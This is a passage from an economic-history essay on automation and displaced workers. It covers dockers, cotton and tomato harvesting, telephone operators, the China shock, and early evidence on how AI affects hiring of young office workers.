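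Employers also still pay the royalty from 1960. They had been keeping half of the money due on cargo above a certain tonnage, but under the new contract they pay it in full. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* estimates that the change could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports.

Estimates of the contract's cost vary. Harold Daggett, the union's president, put it at $35 billion, while a Journal of Commerce analysis from S&P Global estimated $4.95 billion in extra labour costs from the wage rise alone. People who buy imported goods will pay some of this cost, and many of them earn far less than a docker.

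It is unclear how much the ports lose by doing without automated cranes. Levinson wrote in *Automation on the Docks*, during the strike, that in the terminals he had visited around the world, automation "doesn't always pay off". It usually moves more containers per hour of work, but it often doesn't get ships out of port any faster, which is what shipping lines care about most. Terminals also have to pay for the machines, software and technicians even when less cargo arrives than expected. Levinson does not want to preserve jobs that computers do better, but he thinks the union can legitimately seek compensation or retraining for its members.

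The evidence on jobs is also disputed. The union says automation eliminated about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. A study summarised in OODA Loop's *Autonomous Everything* found that paid hours at the two automated terminals there rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, against 13.9% at the conventional ones. The employers' association commissioned the study, and the period ends in a pandemic import boom. The study also doesn't show how many hours the same cargo would have needed without the machines, so the terminals may have used more labour than before and still employed fewer people than they would have without automation.

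### Who could stop the port

The shipping container eliminated dockers' jobs by working as intended, and people in both the union and management saw the losses coming. Thomas Gleason, who led the International Longshoremen's Association in the 1960s, said that "the container is digging our graves". By early 1959, New York's employers had accepted in principle that regular dockers should get some compensation for lost work. In 1963 and 1964, before most of the jobs had gone, the US Department of Labor studied how the ports used their workers and how secure those jobs were.

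The money depended on the dockworkers' bargaining power as well as on foresight. Employers had wanted smaller gangs for years but needed the men's agreement. A strike in 1962–63 closed ports from Maine to Texas for 39 days in total, and President Kennedy had to appoint a special board to end it. British dockers, who held national strikes in 1970 and 1972, won better severance pay. The container could probably have passed the compensation test anywhere, but the winners paid where the losers could keep ships from sailing, and few call-centre clerks have comparable power.

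Almost nobody, however, predicted the losses in the factories. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz studied freight in New York and expected containers to help the city's manufacturers, since they could ship to the South more cheaply than their rivals in New England. He thought clothing, the city's largest industry, would hardly be affected. But cheap freight also made it easier to bring goods into the city. Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua repeat Levinson's example that it is now cheaper for Macy's in Manhattan to buy a dress from Malaysia than from the garment district a few streets away.

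Garment workers could strike too, but that would only have given their employers another reason to leave. The workers also had no share in the container royalty. In the 1970s, a Brooklyn docker with no ship to unload could check in with his card, go home and still collect a full year's pay, while a neighbour whose factory had closed lived on unemployment benefit.

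## What happened when farm machines succeeded?

Farm workers had even less bargaining power than New York's garment workers, and machines have been taking over their tasks since the eighteenth century. The cotton gin, the cotton picker and the tomato harvester all worked as intended. The results included a vast expansion of slavery and a lawsuit against a public university.

### The cotton gin and slavery

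Cotton fibre grows around seeds, which have to come out before spinning. Short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew well in the inland South, has seeds that cling to the fibre, so a person working by hand could clean about a pound a day. In 1793, while staying on a Georgia plantation, Eli Whitney built a gin in which wire teeth on a turning cylinder pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. With it, one person could clean about 50 pounds a day.

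Suppose a picker gathers about 60 pounds of raw cotton a day, which yields 20 pounds of fibre. Cleaning that fibre takes 20 days by hand but less than half a day with the gin. The total time for picking and cleaning falls from 21 days to about a day and a half, and most of that is picking, which the gin did not speed up.

Once cotton could be cleaned cheaply, it became profitable to grow across the inland South, just as demand from British mills was rising. American output grew from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to roughly four million in 1860. Planters forced enslaved people to do the planting, hoeing and picking. Over the same years, the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 to nearly four million. Owners and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, often splitting up families.

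The best evidence of Whitney's motives suggests that he wanted money, although a popular story holds that he hoped his machine would reduce slavery. In a September 1793 letter describing the gin to his father, he did not mention ending slavery. He expected to make a fortune, and wrote that the machine saved labour "without throwing any class of People out of business". He and his partner Phineas Miller, the plantation's manager, planned to clean other planters' cotton and keep two-fifths of it, so they stood to gain from every new acre. Whitney was right that the gin would not put people out of work, but it created far more work than it saved, and enslaved people were forced to do it.

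Historians disagree about how much difference Whitney's gin made. Angela Lakwete argues in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) that Americans were already cleaning short-staple cotton with older roller gins, so Whitney's machine sped up an expansion that had begun without it. A rival inventor, Hodgen Holmes, patented a gin with saw teeth in 1796. Without Whitney's gin, planters would probably have had something similar within a few years, which makes this a case of structural harm as well as harm from a machine working as intended.

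The cotton gin's harm to enslaved people was not a pecuniary externality, because they lost their liberty and their families, and no fall in wages caused that. With a free workforce, the same surge in demand for pickers would have pushed wages up. The gin and the law of slavery together caused the harm, and abolition would have prevented it without any change to the machine.

### Cotton without pickers

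After emancipation, many Black families and poor white families grew cotton as sharecroppers, farming a landowner's plot in exchange for part of the crop. The landowner usually supplied the mule, seed and credit. The harvest still needed huge numbers of workers in the autumn, because cotton ripens unevenly and nobody had built a reliable machine that could pick the ripe fibre and leave the rest of the plant alone.

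Tractors came first, and *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode) describes how some people praised them as a symbol of progressive farming while others condemned them for destroying a way of life built around the horse. In cotton, replacing mules with tractors cut labour by about 30%, according to research cited in *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013). Yet Southern plantations hardly used tractors before the 1930s. A planter who needed 50 families to pick in October usually had to house them all year, so he had little reason to buy a machine that would leave them idle in April.

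The brothers John and Mack Rust patented a mechanical picker in 1933 and worried about its effects. They considered leasing it only to farmers who paid a minimum wage and employed no children, and they planned to put most of their profits into a foundation for displaced sharecroppers. Their company failed in the early 1940s, before it had sold many machines. International Harvester began mass production after the war and sold its working pickers without any such terms, so the brothers' scruples had little effect.

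In October 1944 International Harvester's machines picked a cotton field on the Hopson plantation in Mississippi, in front of a crowd. Each did the work of about 50 people. The owner calculated that a bale cost $5.26 to pick by machine and $39.41 by hand, a saving of 87%. Ordinary users saved less, as they did after McLean's first container voyage. In 1954 a bale cost an estimated $25.76 to pick by machine and $45 by hand, a saving of 43%, which still made hand picking hard to justify.

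Machines picked about 6% of the American cotton crop in 1949, half of it in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that producing a bale, from ploughing to harvest, took 268 hours of labour in the late 1920s, 146 in the late 1940s, 74 in the late 1950s and 30 in the late 1960s. About half of that fall came before machines were picking a tenth of the crop, because of tractors and higher yields.

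### Did machines push people out, or did better jobs pull them away?

The census counted 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930, 347,000 in 1950 and 121,000 in 1959, after which it stopped counting them separately. About two-thirds of that decline had happened by 1950, too early for the mechanical cotton picker to explain it. Federal policy caused some of it. From 1933 the government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and an owner who evicted his tenants could keep their share of the payment. Millions of people also left for better wages in Northern and Western cities, especially during the two world wars.

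Economists have long argued about whether the machines or the migration came first. If the machines came first and forced people off the land, the migrants resemble the retailer's clerks. If people first left for better jobs and planters then bought machines to replace them, most of the migrants gained, and the machines harmed few of them.

These are hard to tell apart in ordinary statistics because departures and machines rose together. Hornbeck and Naidu found a case in which people left for a reason unrelated to machinery. In 1927 the Mississippi burst its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Planters controlled the refugee camps, where guards beat Black workers and forced them to labour on the levees. Many of those workers then left for good. By November, an engineering journal reported that farm-machinery salesmen had been "busy" in the emptied districts.

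The study follows 163 cotton counties in four states from 1900 to 1970. In its simplest form, it estimates:

*Y*<sub>ct</sub> = *β*<sub>t</sub>*Flood*<sub>c</sub> + *α*<sub>c</sub> + *α*<sub>st</sub> + *ε*<sub>ct</sub>

Here *Y* is an outcome such as the value of farm machinery in county *c* and year *t*, and *Flood* is the fraction of the county under water in 1927. The two *α* terms remove permanent differences between counties and anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and *ε* is everything left over. Each *β*<sub>t</sub> measures how far the outcome in a fully flooded county had diverged by that year from the outcome in a dry county in the same state.

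By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to dry ones, and it never recovered. Among people researchers could trace from the 1920 census to the next one, Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to have left the county, while White residents were no more likely to leave. Farms in flooded counties then mechanized. The value of their machinery was back to normal by 1930 and well above that in dry counties by 1940, and the farms later grew larger as well.

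The gap between flooded counties and others widened for decades. If it had come from planters replacing equipment ruined by the flood with newer models, it would have opened at once and closed as other counties caught up. Counties along other large Southern rivers, which the 1927 flood did not reach, showed no similar change. Land values in the flooded counties did not jump, so planters did not seem to expect a gain from mechanising. They had tried hard to keep their workers, and modernised when that failed.

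This is good evidence that a loss of labour brings in machines. But the flood came two decades before mechanical pickers went on general sale, so it doesn't show how many people the picker displaced. For the later period, Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated in 1986 that better wages elsewhere explained 79% of the decline in hand picking, and cheaper machine harvesting only 21%. Wayne Grove and Craig Heinicke, who studied the end of cotton harvest labour between 1949 and 1964, put more emphasis on the machine. Hornbeck and Naidu note that people at the time thought workers' departures and mechanisation influenced each other, and this seems the most plausible reading. Machines became worth buying as workers left, and machines then replaced the autumn work of those who had stayed.

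The workers who stayed in cotton longest probably did worst. In February 1967 the federal minimum wage first applied to large farms, at $1 an hour. Planters in the Mississippi Delta had been paying about $3 a day for weeding. Many turned to weedkiller and more machines, and families with no savings and little schooling lost the last seasonal work they had. A count of people who left cotton would include both a sharecropper's son who left for a Chicago steel mill in 1943 and his cousin who lost weeding work in 1967, but only the cousin clearly lost from the change.

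### A tomato bred for a machine

The tomato harvester began as public research. According to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016), the engineer Colby Lorenzen and the plant breeder Jack Hanna started work on it in 1949 at the University of California's Davis campus. Lorenzen's machine cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit in a single pass. Ordinary tomatoes ripen over several weeks and would have burst, so Hanna bred a tough variety whose fruit ripened all at once. A California company, Blackwelder, built the machines and sold them to farmers who grew tomatoes for canning and ketchup.

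The machines spread much faster than the container, which had taken decades to become as widely used. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* reports that 25 machines picked 0.5% of California's crop in 1961. Machines picked 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970.

Each early machine still needed a crew of about a dozen to ride on it and sort the fruit. In 1965 an acre yielding 21.5 tons took 61 hours of labour by machine and 113 by hand. The cost fell from about $17 a ton to $9.84, partly because sorters earned less than pickers. In the mid-1970s electronic sorters that recognised colour began to replace the human sorters too.

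A harvester was too expensive for a small field, so production moved to bigger farms. Reports of how many growers quit differ widely. One set of figures shows a 21% fall, from 1,072 growers in 1964 to 845 in 1975, while their average tomato acreage rose from 132 to 354. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that the number fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. FERN, a non-profit food and farming news organisation, likewise says the machines displaced 80% of growers. If both starting figures are right, about 3,000 growers left before 1964, when machines still picked only a small part of the crop, so the harvester can't be the main reason. The larger reported decline is therefore a doubtful measure of the machine's effect, though nobody disputes that tomato farms became fewer and larger.

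### The guest workers go home

Growers switched so quickly in 1965 and 1966 because they had just lost most of their pickers. Under the Bracero programme, which began in 1942, Mexican men came to American farms on temporary contracts. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations let the programme lapse at the end of 1964, expecting farmers to offer American workers more jobs at better wages.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) tested that expectation in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* by comparing states according to how heavily their farms had relied on braceros before the programme ended. If removing almost half a million foreign workers had raised pay, wages should have risen fastest in the states that lost the most workers. Instead, wages in those states rose at about the same rate as in states that had never employed braceros. The researchers also found no measurable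 effect on domestic farm employment.

Clemens and colleagues attribute this to how growers adapted. Growers adopted machines for crops that already had them, such as tomatoes and cotton, and tended to grow less of crops that didn't, such as asparagus and strawberries. Either way, they did not need to outbid one another for American pickers. Failing to find an effect does not prove there was none, and state averages could hide gains in particular valleys. Still, the promised rise in wages should have been large enough to see.

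According to the study, some of the jobs that critics later accused the harvester of eliminating would have disappeared or gone to other workers anyway. Immigrants had made up 80–90% of the early tomato workforce, and the law sent many of them home before the machine could replace them. Without the harvester, growers might also have moved production to Mexico or planted other crops.

*Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines* (Martin, 2024), published by a think tank that favours lower immigration, describes a three-volume study for the US Department of Labor that appeared around 1970. Its researchers predicted that farms would need no seasonal workers within ten years, and urged the government to train the workers for other jobs. The prediction was badly wrong. People still pick most fresh fruit and vegetables by hand, because machines bruise them or can't tell which are ripe.

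### Could the winners have repaid the pickers?

In their 1970 paper *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler applied the compensation test to the tomato harvester. They compared the savings from mechanical harvesting with public and private spending on the machine's development, and found a gross return of about 1,000%, or roughly ten dollars for every dollar of research. The return was still highly favourable after they subtracted the wages that displaced pickers had lost.

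The 1,000% is so high partly because the research was cheap. It shows that the money was well spent but says little about whether the gains were large compared with the pickers' losses. That depends on how much the pickers could earn elsewhere. Let *W* be the wages that growers no longer pay on each ton and *M* the cost of the machine per ton. The growers save *W* − *M*. If displaced pickers make up a fraction *r* of their lost wages in other work, they lose (1 − *r*)*W*. The winners can repay them in full only if:

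(1 − *r*)*W* ≤ *W* − *M*, which simplifies to *r* ≥ *M*/*W*

If the whole 1965 cost of hand picking, $17 a ton, was wages, along with $6 of the $9.84 for machine picking, then switching to machines takes $11 a ton in wages from pickers, adds $3.84 in machine costs, and saves growers $7.16. That saving can cover the pickers' loss only if they make up at least 35% of their lost pay through other work. This simple calculation leaves out the benefit of growing more tomatoes, which would make the loss easier to cover.

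Schmitz and Seckler's result was similarly sensitive to assumptions about compensation. In later surveys, the economist Vernon Ruttan and colleagues put the annual return on the research at 37–46% with no compensation, and at 16–28% if the displaced workers had received half of their lost earnings. Most investors would still be happy with the second range, but the workers would have gone without the other half of their earnings. That loss would have been large for a picker in her fifties who spoke little English and never found steady work again.

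Some of the lost picking jobs were replaced by work elsewhere, though not necessarily for the same people. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019) point out in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* that tomato acreage doubled and canneries hired more people, but they regard the harvester's overall effect on farm employment as unknown. In The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle* (1978), the United Farm Workers union gave figures showing that tomato harvest jobs fell from 50,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972, then recovered to 27,000 by 1976.

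The winners are easier to identify. In *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, Kim, Schaible and colleagues estimated the benefits from 1960 to 1977 under four assumptions about what labour would have cost without the machine. Under the lowest labour costs, consumers gained $297 million, and canners and growers about $70 million each. Under the highest, consumers gained $733 million and the other two groups $197 million each. These figures cover only the gains, because the calculation left out displaced workers. Consumers received about two-thirds of the total, mostly a few cents at a time, and few could have known that they owed anything to the workers who lost their jobs.

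### The lawsuit against the University of California

Critics focused on the university. In *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* (1972), the Texan activist Jim Hightower accused America's public agricultural colleges of working for agribusiness at the expense of farm workers, small farmers and consumers. Winner made a subtler criticism. He thought researchers and large growers had reinforced one another for so long that the same interests kept winning and each new machine looked like neutral progress, without anyone having plotted against the pickers.

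This is structural harm, a more persuasive explanation than a conspiracy. Lorenzen and Hanna were trying to solve a real problem for an industry that might otherwise have left California. Nobody had asked them to consider what pickers would do next. The sociologist William Friedland called this "social sleepwalking". *No Hands Touch the Land*, a 1978 Science for the People article by activists who later sued the university, repeated the phrase. Flavio Martinez, a farm worker they interviewed, recalled what growers did with their horses after buying tractors: "they cut the horses' necks and ate horsemeat." The activists wanted the university to stop mechanisation research until it had studied the effects and arranged compensation.

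The United Farm Workers took a milder line when its representatives addressed the university's governing board, the Regents, that February. They said they did not oppose mechanisation and congratulated the researchers on doing "a very good half of the job". They said the other half was helping the people the machines displaced.

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, which supported small farmers and the rural poor, and a number of farm workers sued the university. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* sets out their claims. They said the harvester had put 18,000 workers out of jobs and, at $175,000 a machine, driven 3,500 growers out of business. They also accused some Regents of holding interests in companies that benefited from the research, and argued that spending public money to help private producers was an illegal gift. The university replied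 that its work helped consumers and farms of all sizes, and that the suit was a political attack on academic freedom.

Over eight years, the plaintiffs dropped some of these claims and the court dismissed others, leaving only one, which concerned the Hatch Act, an 1887 federal law that funds farm research at state colleges. In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that the Act required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers. He gave the university 90 days to produce a plan for revising its $116 million-a-year research programme and told it to report on progress for five years.

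The order never took effect in practice. In May 1989 the California Court of Appeal unanimously reversed it in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*. The judges pointed out that the phrase "small family farmer" does not appear in the Hatch Act. The US Department of Agriculture, which administers the law, had approved the university's procedures, and the court deferred to its reading. Federal money made up only 3% of the research budget. The judges added that a court was not the place to debate national farm policy.

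The trial judge made no finding on whether the tomato harvester had harmed anyone, so the appeal dealt only with procedure. The university admitted that it had no process for assessing how its research would affect any particular group, and the appeal court held that the Act didn't require one. Researchers had to show that a project was scientifically sound and within the purposes of the law, but they didn't have to consider who would lose work if it succeeded.

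The losing side still had some influence. In late 1979 the US secretary of agriculture, Bob Bergland, said that labour-saving machinery was not a proper use of federal money. Researchers developing a mechanical lettuce harvester stopped work after the lawsuit began. FERN credits the case with prompting public funding for local and, later, sustainable food programmes. It is doubtful that abandoning the lettuce machine helped farm workers. It preserved jobs that involve bending over rows of lettuces all day, and some of the workers would surely have preferred to lose those jobs to a machine and receive a decent payment.

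### Why the pickers got nothing

According to Schmitz and Seckler, the tomato pickers received no compensation because they had no organisation to demand it. Dockers on both coasts, by contrast, had won guaranteed pay in exchange for accepting machines.

The law helped keep farm workers unorganised. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects most private employees who form unions, excludes farm workers. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that California gave them bargaining rights only in 1975. By then machines had been harvesting nearly all of the tomato crop for five years.

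Farm workers could sometimes win without the law's help. Martin records that in 1966 the United Farm Workers secured a 40% raise for table grape pickers, from $1.25 an hour to $1.75. Ripe fruit spoils in days, so a strike at harvest time is a serious threat, and grape growers had no machine that could pick grapes in good enough condition to sell in shops. Growers of canning tomatoes, which did not have to look good, could buy a harvester instead. Tomato workers were also scattered across hundreds of farms and moved on after a few weeks, whereas a few thousand dockers could close a whole port.

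The other difference was that a public university had developed the harvester, whereas shipping companies had paid for most of their own ships and containers. Taxpayers had little standing to complain about the containers, but pickers could at least argue in court that the public had helped to eliminate their jobs. They had a reasonable moral case that the public owed them something, even though the judges found no such duty in the Hatch Act. The state university could also have attached conditions when it licensed the machine. A charge of 50 cents a ton would have taken about 7% of the growers' saving and, on a crop of four million tons, raised $2 million a year for displaced workers.

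Somebody would then have had to decide whom to pay. Pacific employers and the dockers' union had a register listing the A men and how long they had worked. No such list existed for tomato pickers, many of whom had returned to Mexico or moved to other crops. Charlton and colleagues write that most of the people who lost out because of the harvester were "not even identified".

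## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Nobody kept track of the tomato pickers, but economists have traced American telephone operators who lost work between the world wars and factory workers who lost work to Chinese competition after 2000. In both cases, researchers looked at the people who held the jobs separately from the generation after them.

### The telephone operators

Until the 1920s, most telephone calls in American cities went through an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard. The work grew harder as networks expanded, because the ten-thousandth subscriber to join an exchange added 9,999 possible connections. AT&T, then the country's largest employer, adopted rotary dials and mechanical switches, which let callers connect their own calls. By 1940 these served over half of the American network.

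Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephones by 1940. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as telephone operators fell by 50–80% and never recovered. These jobs had made up only about 2% of employment in this group, but turnover was so high that 10–15% of a generation might once have held one.

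Young women in these cities were still as likely to have a job as before. Most of those who would have become operators took secretarial or restaurant jobs instead, and job advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20%. But in the cities that suffered most in the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the switch.

The women who were already operators did worse. To follow them from one census to the next, Feigenbaum and Gross had to allow for women changing their names when they married, so they used family trees from a genealogy website. They then compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. In simplified form, they estimated:

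*Y* = *β*<sub>1</sub>(*Operator* × *Switch*) + *β*<sub>2</sub>*Operator* + *δ* + other factors

*Y* is an outcome ten years later, such as whether the woman was working. *β*<sub>2</sub> is the usual difference between operators and their neighbours, *δ* covers anything that affected a whole city in that decade, and *β*<sub>1</sub> is the extra effect of the switch on operators. For operators over 25, the switch lowered the chance of still working by about 7 percentage points. Those who kept working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupations, often to a lower-paying one.

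### The factory towns

Chinese imports affected American factory workers much as a machine would, by offering customers a cheaper source of the same goods. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, and *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) traces the aftermath for almost a decade by comparing areas of the United States that had faced more and less import competition.

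The losses persisted to 2019, by which time greater exposure to imports had lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, and 86% of that loss took the form of fewer people having any job. Average real incomes seem to have fallen outright in a substantial fraction of areas, even on generous estimates of how much people saved on cheaper goods.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson later followed individual workers as well as places in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025). They found that by 2013 the hard-hit areas had replaced the lost factory jobs with others, mainly in shops, health care, schools and restaurants. The new jobs tended to pay less and went mostly to newcomers, including immigrants and people who were children in 2000. The original factory workers rarely moved into other sectors and became less likely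 to leave town. By 2019, those who had started in the top third of American earners had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere, while those who had started in the bottom third were much less likely to have a job.

Both studies suggest that an economy adjusts largely as a new generation enters the workforce, which does little for someone who is 50 when the change arrives. Both also compare places that a shock hit with places that it missed or hit less hard, so they cannot detect a loss that affects every place equally. This limitation matters little for telephone exchanges, which AT&T converted one city at a time, but more for AI, which employers everywhere can buy on the same day.

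### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States does not have mass unemployment. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Economists disagree mainly about AI's effect on young people starting office careers.

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026) uses ADP's records on millions of workers, with data up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could speed up, and divides them into five groups.

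Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing their revision in *No Widespread Displacement*, report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

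The decline seems to come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, since departures did not rise much. Base pay has hardly changed. Employment has fallen in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, but it is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. It has fallen for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice.

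Customer service is one of the occupations exposed to AI. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows employment of older customer service representatives holding steady or growing. A retailer that dismisses 400 clerks at once is therefore not typical so far. More retailers probably keep their clerks and stop replacing those who leave.

The 19% figure compares the number of young people working in two groups of occupations and does not count people without work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten who would have become junior programmers become paramedics instead, the groups become 90 and 110, and the gap is 18%, although everybody has a job. The real changes, −11% and +10%, are similar, though the real groups differ in size. Payroll records cannot show whether the gap comes from people taking other jobs or from people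 being out of work, because they leave out anyone who isn't on a payroll.

### Interest rates and other suspects

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing hurts technology companies in particular, and many had hired too many people during the pandemic. Higher rates, rather than AI, may therefore be why a young programmer can't find work.

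Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. In an earlier version, from November 2025, they compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firms, so that a company cutting all its hiring to save money would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. They still found a relative decline of 16%.

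Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about that result in the revision, and they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their estimates are still in the same direction after accounting for each firm's overall hiring, but they now depend more on the choice of method. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

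The education result is hard to interpret. If demand for graduates has weakened for reasons other than AI, the 19% overstates AI's effect. But graduates also do much of the work that AI can do, so adjusting for education may remove some of the real effect. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that raises the same problem on a larger scale. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers also mention interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's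 release, when few employers could have reorganised their offices around it, so AI probably did not cause the early part of the fall.

### Studies that find little or nothing

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examined how the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have lost workers, but the researchers found broad stability. In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

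Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, that used five measures of workers' exposure to AI. On three measures, unemployment did not differ between more and less exposed workers, and on the other two it differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that seems most at risk. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in June, July or August 2026, relative to either earlier summers or the other two groups. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did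 not rise significantly either. The survey reaches few recent graduates in any one month, though, so it could miss a small rise.

These findings are compatible with the payroll study. A 23-year-old whom no software company will hire may sell insurance or go back to university, and in either case she isn't counted as unemployed. The mix of occupations doesn't change when employers fill the same posts with 40-year-olds instead of 23-year-olds. The effect on total employment would also be small. If exposed workers aged 22 to 25 would normally make up 3% of the workforce, losing 19% of them would lower total employment by less than 0.6%, even if none found other work.

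In the older cases, too, much of the adjustment came through hiring. More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment that Autor and colleagues attribute to Chinese imports came from fewer young people starting factory jobs. AT&T nearly stopped recruiting young operators because of its new switches. The fall in hiring of young people is therefore not new, and the harm depends a great deal on what those young people do instead. The would-be operators became typists and waitresses, some for slightly lower pay.

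### A job can get worse before it disappears

Employment figures would miss another kind of loss, which the economist Joshua Gans modeled in *Replaceable but Employed* (July 2026). Gans assumes that, besides pay, workers value producing something useful and knowing that their own performance makes a difference. When a machine can do the same task, their work is just as useful but their own performance makes less of a difference, even if nobody ever switches the machine on.

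A made-up example shows how people could lose their jobs this way. A translator could earn $100 a day elsewhere, but she accepts $80 because doing the work well matters to her. A machine that costs $85 a day can't compete with her. But once it exists, she feels anyone could get the same translation at the press of a button, and she loses most of her satisfaction. She now wants $95 to stay, so the machine is cheaper. Its developer can charge nearly $95 and keep almost $10 a day.

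The invention is profitable but leaves people worse off overall. Before it, the translation cost society $80, which is the $100 she could have produced elsewhere minus $20 of satisfaction. Now it costs $85. The employer loses almost $15 a day and the developer gains almost $10. If she were on a fixed contract that paid more than she needed to stay, she would bear some or all of the loss instead.

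Gans also finds that developers have an extra reason to automate tasks that people find meaningful, because removing the meaning makes the human alternative more expensive. This can lead them to automate work that is more satisfying and pays less.

The loss of meaning is not a pecuniary externality, because the translator would feel it even if her pay stayed the same. Gans treats the loss at firms that never buy the machine as a true externality, closer to harm from factory smoke than to business lost to a new bakery.

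The model does not measure how much people value being needed. Chess players still enjoy the game decades after computers began beating world champions, so this value may be too small to support Gans's argument, at least for activities people choose for their own sake. A clerk who answers complaints might feel little loss of meaning, while a translator or an illustrator might feel a great deal.

### Speed and breadth

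Earlier machines often could not spread until something else changed. Shipping containers needed deep harbours and a standard size. Mechanical telephone switching existed in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) puts the whole process at nearly a century. The tomato harvester took over California's crop in less than a decade, but only after growers had lost most of their pickers.

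People have taken up AI much faster. A survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 46% of American respondents were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But people can use AI without their employers reorganising work around it. A clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up her emails counts as a user, even though her employer still needs her.

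The bigger difference is that AI affects more kinds of work. Telephone operators made up about 1.9% of women's employment in 1920, and customer service representatives made up 1.7% of all American employment in 2017. If AI could replace only customer service representatives, what happened to the operators would be a good guide, with lasting losses for many of the current workers and other jobs for most of the next generation. But an AI model that answers complaints can also type letters, keep records and arrange meetings. Office work of that kind was one of the main alternatives for women who would otherwise have become operators, and it is now exposed to automation at the same time as customer service.

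### Where displaced people could go

The jobs that replaced factory work in the areas hit by Chinese imports included nursing, teaching, cooking and working in shops. Much of this work has to be done in person, so language models threaten it less than they threaten office work. These jobs could employ a lot of displaced clerks, but many of the jobs pay poorly, and a sudden influx of applicants would tend to keep wages low.

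People may also find work that doesn't exist yet. NOMIS Foundation's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes research finding that at least 18% of American workers have jobs that did not exist before 1970. New work tends to pay well because it requires expertise that few people have, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. This helps people who can acquire the expertise, but it is less likely to help a clerk who is dismissed at 55.

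The loss of junior roles may also be a problem for young people, who often gain expertise through such work. According to EconoTimes, Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders will come from if these roles disappear. An individual employer has little reason to solve this problem, because someone it has paid to train may leave for a rival.

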